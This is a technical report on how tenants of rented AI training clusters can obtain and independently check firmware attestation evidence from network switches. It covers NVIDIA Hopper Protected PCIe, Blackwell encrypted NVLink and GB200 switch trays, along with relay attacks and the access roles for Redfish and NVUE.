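# Tenant access to attestation evidence from the network switches of rented AI clusters

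## Rented training clusters, their switches and what attestation evidence is

A training cluster is a set of servers whose graphics processors (GPUs) work together on one AI model. Many developers rent such clusters as tenants from an operator, the company that owns the building, the servers and the network. During training, the GPUs exchange data almost constantly through network switches that the operator configures and updates. The tenant therefore depends on switch firmware (low-level software) that it did not install and usually cannot inspect.

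Remote attestation lets a program on another machine check such firmware. The device uses a protected signing key to sign a statement, called evidence, of which device it is and which firmware it started, and the program checks that statement. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists several network adapters and a switch chip that can do this. However, a switch normally delivers its evidence over a network that only the operator can reach, so a tenant normally can't collect it directly.

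### Inside a rented cluster

A data center built to NVIDIA's design for cloud companies has four networks, according to NVIDIA's *Data Center Architecture*. The fastest, NVLink, connects GPUs to one another within a server or rack through its own switch chips. A GB200 NVL72 rack, for instance, has 72 GPUs and 18 switch chips, with one link from every GPU to every chip, according to NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics*. The cluster interconnect, which uses either InfiniBand or Ethernet, carries GPU traffic between racks. The tenant access network leads to storage and the rest of the data center.

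The fourth is the management network, which the operator uses to configure and query the equipment. NVIDIA's reference architecture for the DGX SuperPOD, a standard cluster of eight-GPU servers, puts the management ports of all devices on this separate network because "there is no use-case where users need access to these ports" (NVIDIA, 2025). NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics* keeps the rule for the newer Rubin servers. NVIDIA's *Network Isolation*, which documents software that assigns machines to tenants, also lists management networks among the things a tenant cannot access and describes filters that block tenant traffic from reaching them.

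Barring tenants from logging in to switches is sensible security, because a tenant who could log in to one could attack every other tenant behind it. But the same restriction also keeps tenants from getting the switches' attestation evidence.

### An example cluster of 48 switches

The interconnect usually has two layers. Servers plug into leaf switches, and every leaf connects to every spine switch above it. Take 1,024 GPUs with one network port each, and switches with 64 ports. Each leaf uses 32 ports for GPUs and 32 for links up to the spines, so it can pass upward as much traffic as it takes in. The counts follow:

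- Leaves: 1,024 GPU ports ÷ 32 per leaf = 32
- Links from leaves to spines: 32 leaves × 32 = 1,024
- Spines, which use all 64 ports for leaves: 1,024 ÷ 64 = 16
- Switches in all: 32 + 16 = 48

Each leaf has 32 upward links to share among 16 spines, which makes two cables per pair. NVIDIA gives the same numbers for 128 servers of eight GPUs. (In the cluster as NVIDIA actually lays it out, one server makes way for the connection to the fabric's management appliance, leaving 1,016 GPUs.)

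NVIDIA wires the servers in blocks of 32, with eight leaf switches per block, so that GPUs in the same position in each server share a leaf. A message between two GPUs on the same leaf crosses one switch, while a message that has to change leaf crosses three (a leaf, one of the 16 spines and another leaf). The 48 switches do not include the NVLink switches inside the servers.

Two layers of 64-port switches can connect at most 2,048 GPUs, because each spine switch then uses all 64 of its ports to connect to leaf switches. Bigger clusters add a third layer of core switches. For 16,384 GPUs, NVIDIA's table lists 512 leaf, 512 spine and 256 core switches, a total of 1,280 devices whose firmware a tenant might want to know about.

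### What a subverted switch could do

Servers in a cluster exchange training data by remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which a network card reads or writes another machine's memory without going through that machine's processor. *R2CC* (2025), a paper on surviving network failures in training, explains that the cards access GPU memory the same way. RDMA has no built-in encryption, according to *Securing High-Performance Data Transfers* (2026). Unless the tenant adds encryption, which is an alternative to attesting the switch, a subverted switch can read whatever passes through it, including gradients and, depending on how the developer splits the model, weights. It can also alter the data. The Ethernet version of RDMA protects packets with a checksum, but the checksum involves no secret key, so whoever changes a packet can compute a new one. *RoCE BALBOA* (2025), which presents an open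 RDMA design for network cards, cites earlier demonstrations of how easily an attacker can hijack an existing RDMA connection. A subverted switch can also drop or misdirect packets, a cruder attack that would stall a job whose GPUs wait for each other at every step. Some switches also do arithmetic. NVIDIA's NVLink switches perform part of the collective operations of training inside the network, so a subverted one could return a false result without tampering with packets. A switch can also break the separation between tenants. InfiniBand separates them with partition keys, which are labels that the operator's software assigns to ports so that only hosts with a common label can communicate. A subverted switch can defeat this separation by relabeling packets or copying them to another port.

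Attackers have done similar things to ordinary networks. IC3's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), a joint government advisory, describes a campaign against telecommunications, government and military networks, among others. TechNadu's *CISA Warns of Global Chinese State-Sponsored Cyber Espionage Campaign* reports that the intruders changed router configurations and mirrored traffic to steal data. Andrea Fortuna's *Operation Zero Disco* (2025) describes another campaign, in which attackers infected Cisco switches and used them to connect network segments that were supposed to be separate.

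Those are not AI clusters, but AI clusters use some of the same equipment. In September 2026 the Western Australian government's security operations center (WASOC) warned that a flaw in some Cisco data-center switches could let an attacker run code with full privileges (*Cisco Nexus 9000 Series Switch Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*, 2026). One of the affected models, the N9364E-SG2-O, is in Cisco's published reference design for clusters of up to 1,152 GPUs. Cisco had released a fix, and WASOC had no reports of exploitation on its government's networks.

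### Roles and one exchange

The standard vocabulary for attestation comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that writes internet standards. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues (2023), in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, also known as RFC 9334, define roles and leave open who fills them. For a rented switch the assignment looks like this:

| Role | What it does | Who fills it in a rented cluster |
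|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about itself | The switch |
| Endorser | Vouches for the attester's signing key and measuring hardware | The manufacturer |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the firmware hashes to expect | Usually the manufacturer |
| Verifier | Checks evidence and signs an attestation result | A service of the operator or the manufacturer, or the tenant's own program |
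| Verifier owner | Sets the rules of that check | Normally whoever runs the verifier |
| Relying party | Acts on the result, by rules that its own owner sets | The tenant |

A switch starts preparing its attestation evidence when it boots. A small piece of trusted hardware, the root of trust, computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of the first piece of software before running it. That software hashes the next piece, and so on up to the operating system. No stage must be able to rewrite the record about itself, because malicious firmware could then record the hash of legitimate firmware in place of its own.

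1. The verifier generates a nonce, a random number that nobody could have predicted, and sends it to the switch.
2. The root of trust signs the nonce together with the stored hashes, using a private key that stays inside the hardware. The result is the evidence.
3. The verifier compares the nonce in the evidence with the one it sent. If they match, the signature is newer than the nonce, and the evidence is not a recording.
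4. The verifier checks the signature with the public key in the switch's certificate. It then follows the chain of certificates, each signed with the key of the next, up to a manufacturer's root certificate that it already holds, and checks that none of them has been revoked.
5. The verifier compares the hashes with the reference values.
6. The verifier signs an attestation result, and the relying party decides what to do with it.

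*A Survey on Hardware Approaches for Remote Attestation in Network Infrastructures* (Sfyrakis and Gross, 2020) described the same challenge, attest and verify stages for network devices. Devices deliver the evidence in different ways. A Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip found in many servers and switches, returns a signed report called a quote, while NVIDIA's network chips use SPDM, a protocol for requesting certificates and signed measurements from a hardware component.

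The nonce dates only the signature. Birkholz and colleagues warn that a device may have recorded the values long before it signed them. A switch that started clean in March and was compromised in June can still sign its March hashes in July. For something like the Cisco flaw, start-up evidence would therefore be useful for showing whether the switch had booted the repaired software, but it would not show whether an attacker had got in through the flaw beforehand and was still running code in memory.

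### Two routes to the relying party

In RFC 9334's passport model, the device sends its evidence to a verifier, gets back a signed result, and presents that result to any relying party that asks. The relying party does not receive the hashes. In the background-check model, the device sends its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to a verifier of its choosing. In one variation, the verifier and relying party are on the same machine, so the tenant does the whole check itself.

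The passport route is easier for a tenant to arrange. The verifier can run on the management network, next to the switches, and only a small signed result has to leave that network. The tenant needs to recognize only the verifier's signature. But the value of the result depends on who controls the verifier. If the operator does, the signature adds little to the operator's own assurance that the switches are fine. Freshness also takes more work to establish, because the result may be hours old when the tenant sees it. The result therefore needs an expiry time or some other proof of its age.

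The background-check route gives the tenant the evidence itself and lets the tenant's own verifier choose the nonce. But an operator could reasonably refuse it, because evidence exposes firmware versions, and Birkholz and colleagues note that knowing a device runs a vulnerable version helps an attacker target it. If several tenants share a switch, each would learn the firmware versions of equipment that also serves the others.

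### Three tests for a tenant

Whether attestation is worth anything to a tenant comes down to three tests:

- Can the tenant obtain the evidence, or at least a result based on it?
- Can the tenant check it without trusting the operator?
- Does the evidence come from the switches that the tenant's traffic uses?

Whether a tenant can obtain attestation evidence depends mostly on who is allowed to connect to the switch. *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules* (Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay, 2024), the IETF's guidance for routers and switches, assumes that a network administrator receives the evidence, typically over a management network. If another party agrees to relay the signed evidence, a tenant does not strictly need its own connection to each of 48 switches, because the tenant could detect any change made along the way.

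An independent check needs four things that do not come from the operator: a nonce, the manufacturer's root certificate, the reference values, and a verifier that the tenant runs or has its own reasons to trust. If the operator can swap any of these, it can make bad firmware pass or old evidence look new. The usual cloud arrangement does not meet this requirement. In NVIDIA's *Workload Isolation*, part of its guidance for cloud operators, the verifier is a service in the cloud's own control plane that queries each host's TPM. The operator can use this to check its machines, but it does not give the tenant an independent check. Even a tenant with an independent check has to trust the manufacturer, because there is no evidence about the root of trust itself, only the manufacturer's endorsement.

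The last test is the easiest to overlook. A valid certificate chain proves that the manufacturer made the device, and matching hashes prove that the device started approved firmware. All 48 switches in the example could pass both checks, but so could a spare switch in a storeroom. Birkholz and colleagues describe a company that checks attestation before admitting laptops to its network. The company wants to admit only the laptops it owns, not every healthy laptop of a certain make. An owner can record the keys of its own devices, but a tenant has never handled the switches and has no such list unless it gets one from the operator.

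Suppose a tenant rents four servers, with 32 GPUs in total, in one block of the example cluster. Its traffic enters eight leaf switches and may cross any of the 16 spine switches between them, so the tenant needs evidence from up to 24 specific switches. None of the six steps in the exchange ties a signing key to the cables of a particular switch, so whoever controls the path to the switches could answer the tenant's challenge with genuine evidence from a different, clean device. This is called a relay attack.

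## NVSwitches inside a rented eight-GPU server

A tenant can collect switch evidence directly on one kind of rented server. The operator assigns the tenant's virtual machine the server's eight GPUs along with the NVSwitches, the chips that connect them. NVIDIA calls this arrangement Protected PCIe, after PCI Express (PCIe), the standard connection between a server's processor and its devices. It exists only for Hopper GPUs, which include the H100 and H200.

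### Four switches in the tenant's own machine

An eight-GPU Hopper server has four NVSwitches on the same board as the GPUs. Each GPU has 18 NVLink connections, four to each of two switches and five to each of the other two, according to NVIDIA's guide to Fabric Manager, the program that configures the switches. The switches also appear as PCIe devices, so the hypervisor, the operator's software for running virtual machines, can assign a switch to a virtual machine the same way it assigns a GPU.

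Protected PCIe mode assigns all eight GPUs to a single confidential virtual machine, according to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025). The processor protects that machine's memory from the hypervisor and the operator's other software. Data is encrypted between the processor and the GPUs, but not between GPUs over NVLink. NVIDIA's release notes (2025) limit the mode to air-cooled servers in which one virtual machine has all eight GPUs and all four switches, so two tenants never share an NVSwitch. The tenant can't turn the mode on, because that takes a privileged command on the host.

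NVIDIA deliberately left the links between GPUs unencrypted in this mode, citing performance in its announcement. The announcement also lists attestation of the switches as a change in the same release, which partly makes up for the lack of encryption. GPUs in this mode can exchange data directly only over NVLink, so all data they exchange directly passes through a switch unencrypted, exposed to any altered firmware there.

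However, attestation can't reveal a tap on the wires. In *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user asked whether a physical attack could expose NVLink data, and the reply confirmed that it could. It added that NVLink decoding equipment is probably hard to obtain, that the attacker would probably have to modify the circuit board, and that the tap might disturb the signal enough for the user to notice. These obstacles would hinder an intruder more than an operator, who has the board in its own building.

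The mode also covers only the traffic inside a server. A tenant with four servers in the example cluster would run the check four times, for 16 NVSwitches, and would still have no evidence from the 24 leaf and spine switches. Training across servers becomes less efficient too, because the confidential modes in NVIDIA's August 2025 release did not support GPUDirect RDMA, the feature that lets network cards read GPU memory directly. Data for another server has to go through the virtual machine's memory first.

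### Collecting the evidence

The tenant runs a program called the PPCIE Verifier inside the virtual machine. NVIDIA's *Architecture* sets out its work in 16 steps, which come down to these:

1. The tenant chooses local or remote checking. The program counts the GPUs and switches and confirms that each one is in the right mode.
2. The program attests the GPUs, and goes on to the switches only if they pass.
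3. It sends a nonce to each switch and gets back a signed report, along with the certificate chain for the key that signed it.
4. A verifier on the same machine, or NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service, checks the reports. The program then applies a set of rules to the results.
5. The program checks that the GPUs and switches are connected as expected.
6. It marks the GPUs as ready for work and shows the tenant the result of each stage.

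NVIDIA's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example* shows the output of a complete run. The program finds eight GPUs and four NVSwitches, generates one 256-bit nonce for the GPUs and another for the switches, fetches evidence from the four switches by their identifiers, and reports success at every stage. The request goes from the tenant's machine to the switch over PCIe, so it bypasses the management network. The tenant can repeat it at any time without asking the operator.

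A tenant can trust a program inside a rented machine only as far as it trusts the machine itself, so it has to attest the confidential virtual machine first, using evidence from the AMD or Intel processor. The verifier accepts evidence files and a nonce chosen by the tenant, according to NVIDIA's *Quick Start Guide*. The tenant could therefore also choose the nonce on a computer in its own office, collect the reports in the rented machine and check them on the office computer.

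The switches sometimes fail to initialize inside the virtual machine. In a January 2026 forum thread, *After launched the 8 gpu tdx vm, nvswitch raise error*, a user described this failure after putting eight GPUs and four switches into Protected PCIe mode. Hard reboots and servers from different vendors hadn't fixed it.

### The claims in the result

The verifier turns each switch's report into a list of claims. NVIDIA's *nvSwitch Claims* defines more than 20 per switch, of which these matter most to a tenant:

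| Claim | What it records | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Nonce match | Whether the report contains the nonce that the switch received | A recording of an old report |
| Signature and certificate status | Whether the signature is valid, and whether the certificates are valid, expired or revoked | A counterfeit switch, or one whose certificate NVIDIA has revoked |
| Measurement result | Whether the measurements match NVIDIA's reference values | Altered firmware |
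| Secure boot | Whether the switch has secure boot on, which blocks firmware without a valid signature | Firmware that NVIDIA never signed |
| Debug state | Whether the switch's debugging facilities are on | Someone inspecting or changing a running switch |
| Switch and GPU identifiers | Which switch this is, and which GPUs it connects to | A report from a switch in another server |

The debug state deserves a separate look because a switch running approved firmware can still be unsafe. Debugging facilities let engineers see inside a chip, and an attacker who can use them may not need to alter the firmware.

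The verifier compares the switch's measurements with the reference values for the firmware version the switch is running, so an old version with a known flaw can pass as long as NVIDIA has not revoked the certificate behind those values. A tenant that wants to require a minimum version has to check the version claim against its own rule, because NVIDIA does not let users configure the PPCIE Verifier's built-in rules.

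The information in the result also depends on the version of the claims. Secure boot, debug state and the connection identifiers appear in version 3.0 but not in version 2.0, which NVIDIA's service also supports. Even in version 3.0, NVIDIA marks the connection identifiers as optional. A tenant who receives a result without them can know that the firmware is good but not that the evidence came from the right switches.

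### How the connections expose a foreign switch

Suppose a tenant's server has eight GPUs and four switches, and someone has altered the firmware of one switch. If that switch returns its actual firmware hashes in response to the tenant's challenge, they won't match the reference values. If the operator leaves that switch out, the tenant gets only three reports from a board that should have four switches.

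A relay attack would be harder to detect. The operator, which controls the hypervisor, might pass the challenge for D to switch E, a clean switch of the same model in the next server. E's signature is genuine, its hashes match and its report contains the tenant's nonce. But the report also lists the GPUs that E connects to, which are GPUs 9 to 16. The reports from A, B and C all list GPUs 1 to 8, so the tenant can detect the substitution.

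This works because neither switch can produce a report with both clean hashes and the right connections. If D runs firmware that misreports its connections, its hashes won't be clean. E has clean hashes, so its firmware reports its connections truthfully. This assumes that a switch gets the GPU identifiers over the links themselves. If it got them from software on the host, the operator could supply false ones.

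The tenant has to compare the GPU lists in the four switch reports with the GPUs in its own virtual machine. Comparing the reports only with each other is not enough, because the operator could relay all four challenges to the next server, and the reports would then all list GPUs 9 to 16. The tenant can be fairly sure which GPUs are in its virtual machine, because the driver there sets up a secret key with each GPU's firmware, as Nertney and Mandakolathur describe. The GPU that holds the key is the one that receives the tenant's data.

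The storeroom switch from the previous section would fail in the same way, because it isn't connected to any of the tenant's GPUs. Protected PCIe can therefore show that the evidence comes from the switches in use.

### Trust in NVIDIA's service

In remote checking, the tenant sends the reports to NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service and accepts its signed conclusion. The company that made the switches then does the check instead of the operator, so the tenant may not have gained anything.

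Moving the check from the operator to NVIDIA removes one party that could cheat and adds none, because the tenant depends on NVIDIA either way. Even the local verifier needs NVIDIA's root certificate, checks whether any certificate has been revoked, and fetches the reference values from a server, for which the example address in NVIDIA's *Quick Start Guide* is NVIDIA's own. NVIDIA could deceive a tenant by signing malicious firmware and publishing matching reference values, and both kinds of check would pass. The operator can't do either.

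An attacker who stole the remote service's signing key could approve any switch, while a tenant who checked locally would still catch the altered firmware. Using the service also lets its operator see the tenant's hardware identifiers and when the tenant runs its checks. Local checking avoids both problems and lets the tenant keep the original reports and re-examine them if NVIDIA later announces a flaw. It is the better choice for a cautious tenant, particularly since NVIDIA publishes the verifier under an open-source license.

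Confident Security, which sells private AI inference, has released an open-source library called go-nvtrust. Sam's *Open-Sourcing go-nvtrust a Go Library for NVIDIA GPU and NVSwitch Confidential Computing* describes it as a way to collect evidence from Hopper and Blackwell GPUs and from the LS10, the NVSwitch chip in Hopper servers. The library lets Go programs use libnvidia-nscq, NVIDIA's own library for NVSwitch attestation. It gives developers another way to collect evidence, but still relies on NVIDIA's remote service to check it.

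Google Cloud's reference documentation for its Confidential Computing service defines a message for Protected PCIe, with one list for GPU evidence and another for switch evidence. Each entry in the switch list, called SwitchInfo, has fields for the switch's identifier, its certificate chain and its raw report in SPDM format. If the tenant rents the server from Google and also has Google check the evidence, the operator is again the verifier. However, the tenant's machine holds the raw reports before it sends them, so it could also check them locally. The fields are all optional, and their existence does not establish that Google rents out servers in Protected PCIe mode.

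### Encrypted NVLink on HGX B200 and B300

NVIDIA's newer Blackwell-generation servers, the HGX B200 and B300, have eight GPUs and two NVSwitches. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* says they encrypt NVLink traffic for up to eight GPUs in confidential mode. A reply in the forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* says Blackwell GPUs have dedicated circuits that encrypt at close to the full speed of the link. A user later confirmed in the thread that eight-GPU B200 servers were working with full NVLink encryption. NVIDIA says the protection in its related Grace Blackwell products covers integrity as well as confidentiality, which means a receiving GPU can detect altered data.

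Hopper left encryption out to avoid a slowdown that newer hardware largely eliminates. On an HGX B300, NVIDIA measured throughput 1.0 to 7.5 percent lower with confidential computing on, depending on the workload. That test measured large language model inference, and training may behave differently.

NVIDIA's instructions suggest that the switches in B200 and B300 servers no longer attest to the tenant. According to NVIDIA's *Attestation*, switch attestation requires an LS10 switch that supports Protected PCIe, which works only on Hopper. NVIDIA's description of the evidence for a Blackwell server includes a report from the GPU and measurements from the processor, but nothing from a switch. go-nvtrust supports Blackwell GPUs, but the only switch it lists is the LS10. A B200 or B300 tenant should therefore expect evidence about the GPUs and the processor but none about the two NVSwitches.

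The NVSwitches on these boards no longer appear as PCIe devices, and software reaches them through a separate bridge chip. The operator can assign the bridge to a virtual machine, but in *Deployment Guide for Confidential Computing*, Nertney (2026) installs Fabric Manager on the host instead, noting that it could also run in the tenant's virtual machine or a maintenance one. Instructions from the compute provider Targon also put it on the host. With Fabric Manager there, the operator controls the switches, and the tenant relies on encryption to keep the switches from reading its traffic. The switches can still drop traffic, but Nertney and Mandakolathur exclude denial of service from the threats that confidential mode addresses.

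### Shared NVSwitches

Operators often want to divide an eight-GPU server among several tenants. NVIDIA recommends what it calls the shared NVSwitch model for this. The operator runs a small service virtual machine that holds all the NVSwitches and runs Fabric Manager. Tenants get virtual machines with one, two, four or eight GPUs and can't see the switches. Before a tenant's machine starts, Fabric Manager activates a partition, a group of GPUs that may exchange data over NVLink, and programs the switches to block access to GPUs outside it. The cloud software company OpenNebula offers an integration built on this model.

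A tenant in this position can't run the PPCIE Verifier as NVIDIA intends, because NVIDIA's *Protected PCIE Verifier (1.x version)* requires eight GPUs and four switches assigned to a single tenant. What other evidence the tenant can reach depends on the hardware:

- With one Hopper GPU in a confidential virtual machine, the tenant can attest that GPU. It has no other GPU to reach over NVLink, so the switches matter little.
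- With several Hopper GPUs, the tenant falls outside both of NVIDIA's confidential modes for that generation: one accepts a single GPU, and the other needs the switches as well. NVIDIA's instructions for attesting GPUs also start from a confidential virtual machine, so they don't provide for this tenant either.
- With several Blackwell GPUs in confidential mode, the tenant can attest the GPUs and rely on encrypted NVLink, even if the operator runs Fabric Manager.

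The operator could still try to help the Hopper tenant by collecting the switches' reports in the service machine, using a nonce from the tenant, and passing them on. The signatures would reveal any changes made on the way, and the GPU identifiers would show whether the tenant's GPUs connect to those switches. The reports would also disclose the identifiers of the other tenants' GPUs. On H100 and later servers, GPUs in a tenant's machine already send special packets over NVLink to Fabric Manager in the service machine to set up their connections. NVIDIA describes this path as a way to configure the links, not to request evidence.

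An attestation report showing that a shared switch runs genuine firmware would not prove that its tenants are isolated from each other. That isolation depends on the partition Fabric Manager programmed, which none of NVIDIA's switch claims records, and genuine firmware would apply a bad configuration too. In Protected PCIe mode, the tenant runs Fabric Manager itself and shares the switches with no other tenant, whereas in the shared model it has to trust the operator to have set the partition correctly.

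## NVLink switch trays in a GB200 NVL72 rack

In a GB200 NVL72 rack, NVLink connects 72 GPUs instead of eight, and the switches are in separate trays instead of inside the servers. The rack has 18 compute trays, which hold the GPUs, and nine switch trays, according to a partitioning guide by NVIDIA (2025). NVIDIA's *Deployment Summary Validation Checklist* has installers confirm the same numbers. Each switch tray contains two NVSwitch chips, for a total of 18 in the rack.

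Each switch tray has a control processor that runs NVOS, NVIDIA's Linux-based operating system for these trays. It also has a baseboard management controller (BMC), a separate small computer that monitors the tray and updates its firmware. The tray can produce detailed attestation evidence, and a tenant could check much of it independently. But the tray provides this evidence only through its management ports and only to someone with a login, normally the operator in a rented rack.

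### The evidence from one tray

NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View* lists the parts of a tray that can attest. It is part of version 5.0 of the company's attestation document, dated March 4, 2026 (NVIDIA, 2026). The revision history in NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* includes a later version, 6.0.

| Part of the tray | What its evidence covers | Form of the evidence |
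|---|---|---|
| BMC | The BMC's firmware | SPDM response |
| FPGA, a programmable logic chip | The configuration that the chip loads | SPDM response |
| Control processor | The UEFI firmware that starts the processor | SPDM response |
| First NVSwitch | The switch chip's firmware | SPDM response |
| Second NVSwitch | The switch chip's firmware | SPDM response |
| TPM of the control processor | The NVOS bootloaders and some UEFI settings | TPM quote |

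The SPDM responses come from roots of trust outside the components. Each measures the firmware in its component's flash memory and signs the result with its own key. NVIDIA supplies a certificate chain for that key.

Each response contains 64 measurements, which NVIDIA's *eRoT Measurements* describes individually. They include hashes of the firmware that the component booted, the root of trust's own firmware, and the fuses that block old versions and revoked keys. NVIDIA publishes reference values for 28 of them. The rest are unused or hold values such as serial numbers and build dates, which a verifier should ignore when comparing the response with the reference.

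One of the 28 measurements shows whether anyone has installed a debug token, a file that unlocks debugging functions, and how many times. The reference value is presumably zero, so a tray that has ever had a token installed would fail the check, even if someone has since removed the token. This is useful to a tenant, who can't otherwise know what happened to the tray before the lease began.

A healthy tray can also fail attestation just after a firmware update. Each component keeps two copies of its firmware, one in use and one spare, and the reference values apply only when both are the same. After an update, the tray takes a few minutes to copy the new version into the spare slot. A tenant who checks during those minutes will see a mismatch and should try again before drawing conclusions.

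The TPM quote is weaker evidence. The TPM records start-up in a set of registers, each holding a running hash of one stage. According to NVIDIA's *TPM Measurements* (2025), only two of the eight registers it lists have reference values, register 0 (core firmware) and register 7 (secure boot policy). Register 4, which covers the bootloaders, has no reference value, even though the bootloaders are the main thing the quote adds to the SPDM responses.

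A tenant could partly work around this. Register 7 shows whether the firmware requires signed bootloaders and whose signatures it accepts. The tenant could also compare the register 4 values from the nine trays, which should match if all nine run the same release. That comparison would reveal a single altered tray, but not if the operator had altered all nine in the same way.

### Fetching it through the BMC

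The BMC gathers the SPDM responses inside the tray and hands them out through Redfish, a standard web interface for managing hardware. It has its own Ethernet port for this. After logging in, a client goes through these steps:

1. It requests the list at the address `/redfish/v1/ComponentIntegrity`. The reply names the five roots of trust.
2. It downloads the certificate chain of one of them.
3. It posts a request for signed measurements, with a nonce, the number of the certificate slot (0, where NVIDIA's chain is) and a code that selects all the measurements.
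4. The BMC starts a task and returns an address where the client can follow its progress. The client asks there until the task is complete.
5. The client fetches the result, a block of signed data along with the names of the hash and signature algorithms.

It then repeats steps 2 to 5 for the other four.

The TPM quote is not available this way. A schema from DMTF, the industry body behind the Redfish standard, defines a command for signed TPM measurements, but NVIDIA states that the tray's BMC does not provide them.

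### Fetching it through the operating system

NVOS has an interface called NVUE, which an administrator can use through typed commands or web requests. It listens on two other Ethernet ports connected to the control processor. NVUE can return the same five SPDM responses as Redfish, and it is the only interface that can return the TPM quote.

To get the SPDM responses, the client sends one command to generate measurements and others to read the measurements and certificates. The nonce is optional here, and the BMC generates one if the client leaves it out. A tenant who receives evidence from someone else therefore has to check that it contains the tenant's own nonce.

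The quote leaves the tray by a different route. In NVIDIA's *TPM Commands*, the client specifies the registers and a nonce of up to 512 bits. NVOS writes the quote to a file, and a second command uploads the file to a server the client names. The client uploads the TPM's certificate the same way. The manual lists the permitted registers as 1 to 30, although register 0 is one of the two with reference values. This may be an error, but a tenant negotiating for quotes should ask to see a sample first.

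NVIDIA describes no way to request any of this over NVLink. Protected PCIe lets a tenant's software request evidence from the switches directly, but NVIDIA documents no equivalent for tenant software on a GB200 compute tray, even though the tray sends its GPU traffic through the switch trays.

### Fifty-four signatures per rack

A full check of one rack involves:

- SPDM responses: 9 trays × 5 = 45
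- TPM quotes: 9 trays × 1 = 9
- Signed responses in all: 45 + 9 = 54

The 45 SPDM responses contain 28 values each, or 1,260 in total, to compare with NVIDIA's references, and the nine quotes add 18. A program can make these comparisons quickly. Fourteen racks have 1,008 GPUs, roughly the size of the 1,024-GPU example cluster. A developer renting them would need 756 signed responses (54 per rack) for NVLink alone, plus any it could get from the leaf and spine switches between the racks.

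Every GPU in the rack connects to every switch chip, so even a tenant renting a single compute tray of four GPUs sends traffic through all nine switch trays. Tenants in the same rack therefore share every switch chip, although each has its own links from GPUs to switches.

### Checking it without the operator

A tenant that obtained the 54 responses could run its own verifier. NVIDIA says it supports custom verifiers, and it signs its reference values. NVIDIA's *SPDM Reference Measurements* explains how to unpack these values with cocli, an open-source tool, and match each set to the right component. Both NVSwitches in a tray share one set because they should run the same firmware except briefly during an update.

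A tenant may find it harder to get the reference files than to use them. NVIDIA provides them with its firmware releases, which the operator installs. NVIDIA's *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest (CoRIM)* says the files for certain devices are also on a public reference service, but a tenant would have to confirm that those devices include the GB200 switch tray. The operator could instead pass the files to the tenant, who could detect any change by checking NVIDIA's signature. The operator could still choose an old file to match old firmware, so the tenant would need to set its own minimum version here too.

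A more serious gap is that nothing in the evidence identifies the rack. Unlike the report from a Hopper server's NVSwitch, the 64 measurements from a GB200 root of trust contain no GPU identifiers that could expose a relay attack. They include the root of trust's serial number and a number for its tray, but no rack serial number. The tenant can read the rack's serial number and its own trays' positions with `nvidia-smi`, NVIDIA's command-line tool for GPUs, but the switch evidence contains nothing to compare them with.

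The operator could therefore answer all 54 challenges from a different, clean rack. It couldn't use a single clean tray nine times, because the 45 roots of trust should all have different serial numbers. The serial numbers would also show whether the evidence came from the same hardware in June as in May. But a tenant without an independent list of the serial numbers in its rack can't tell whether the evidence has come from another rack from the start.

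Logging in to the trays directly would not solve this. The tenant would connect to an address on a network the operator runs, and the operator can point that address at any tray.

### What a tenant account could do

If an operator offered the tenant a login, the account would need permission to submit a nonce and read the result, and ideally to do nothing else. The interface determines how closely the operator could limit the account to those two actions.

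An NVIDIA manual lists three Redfish roles for the switch BMC: Administrator, Operator and ReadOnly. A tenant would need more than read access to submit a nonce. DMTF publishes a table of the privileges each Redfish request requires, and Mills's *Update Privilege Registry from 1.3.0 to 1.5.0* added one version of it to OpenBMC, an open-source BMC firmware. In that version, anyone who can log in may read the attestation resources, but posting to them requires the ConfigureManager privilege, which only Administrator has among the standard Redfish roles.

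In the version of DMTF's table that Google uses for its own BMC code, even reading a certificate requires the ConfigureManager privilege. Under that version, a ReadOnly tenant could download signed measurements but not the certificate chain it needs to check them. The operator could send the chain separately, since certificates aren't secret. NVIDIA's switch BMC may apply different rules from DMTF's table, so an operator would have to test this on a tray.

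A provider cannot safely give a tenant an Administrator account. The same Redfish service also installs firmware on the tray, as another NVIDIA manual describes, so a tenant who could check the firmware through this account could also replace it, and every other tenant in the rack relies on that firmware.

NVUE gives the operator finer control. It has two built-in roles, `admin` and `monitor`, and NVIDIA's *Role Based Access Control* explains how to create more. A custom role allows or denies particular branches of the command tree, with separate permissions for reading, changing settings and running actions. It denies everything the operator hasn't listed. NVIDIA's *Role Based Access Control Commands* dates custom roles to NVOS release 25.02.4282, so trays with older software have only the two built-in roles.

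| Interface and role | Submit a nonce for SPDM | Read SPDM results | Get a TPM quote | What else the account allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redfish ReadOnly | No | Yes, perhaps without certificates | No | Reading most other information about the tray |
| Redfish Operator | No | Yes, perhaps without certificates | No | Changing some hardware settings |
| Redfish Administrator | Yes | Yes | No | Replacing firmware and managing accounts |
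| NVUE `monitor` | No | Yes | No | Reading the switch's whole configuration |
| NVUE `admin` | Yes | Yes | Yes | Changing anything, including partitions |
| NVUE custom role | If the operator allows it | If the operator allows it | If the operator allows it | Only what the operator lists |

(The Redfish rows assume DMTF's default privileges.)

The `monitor` role is a poor fit for tenants who need attestation evidence. NVIDIA's *SPDM Commands* classifies generating measurements as an action, which `monitor` can't run, so a tenant with this role could read only measurements that someone else had requested. The tenant could also read nearly everything else, including the list of user accounts and, on the tray that controls the partitions, which GPUs belong to which partition. In a shared rack, that would show the tenant how many GPUs other tenants have.

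A custom role could let the tenant read and run actions only under `/system/security/spdm`. This looks safe enough to try, although NVIDIA gives no example of a role for attestation. Letting the tenant get the TPM quote as well would take more care, because the branch for TPM commands also contains the commands that import and delete the owner's attestation certificate. The operator would have to deny those separately. The upload command also makes the switch open a connection to any server the tenant names. Few operators would want a customer to control outgoing connections from their management network, even if the tenant could upload only the quote and two certificate files.

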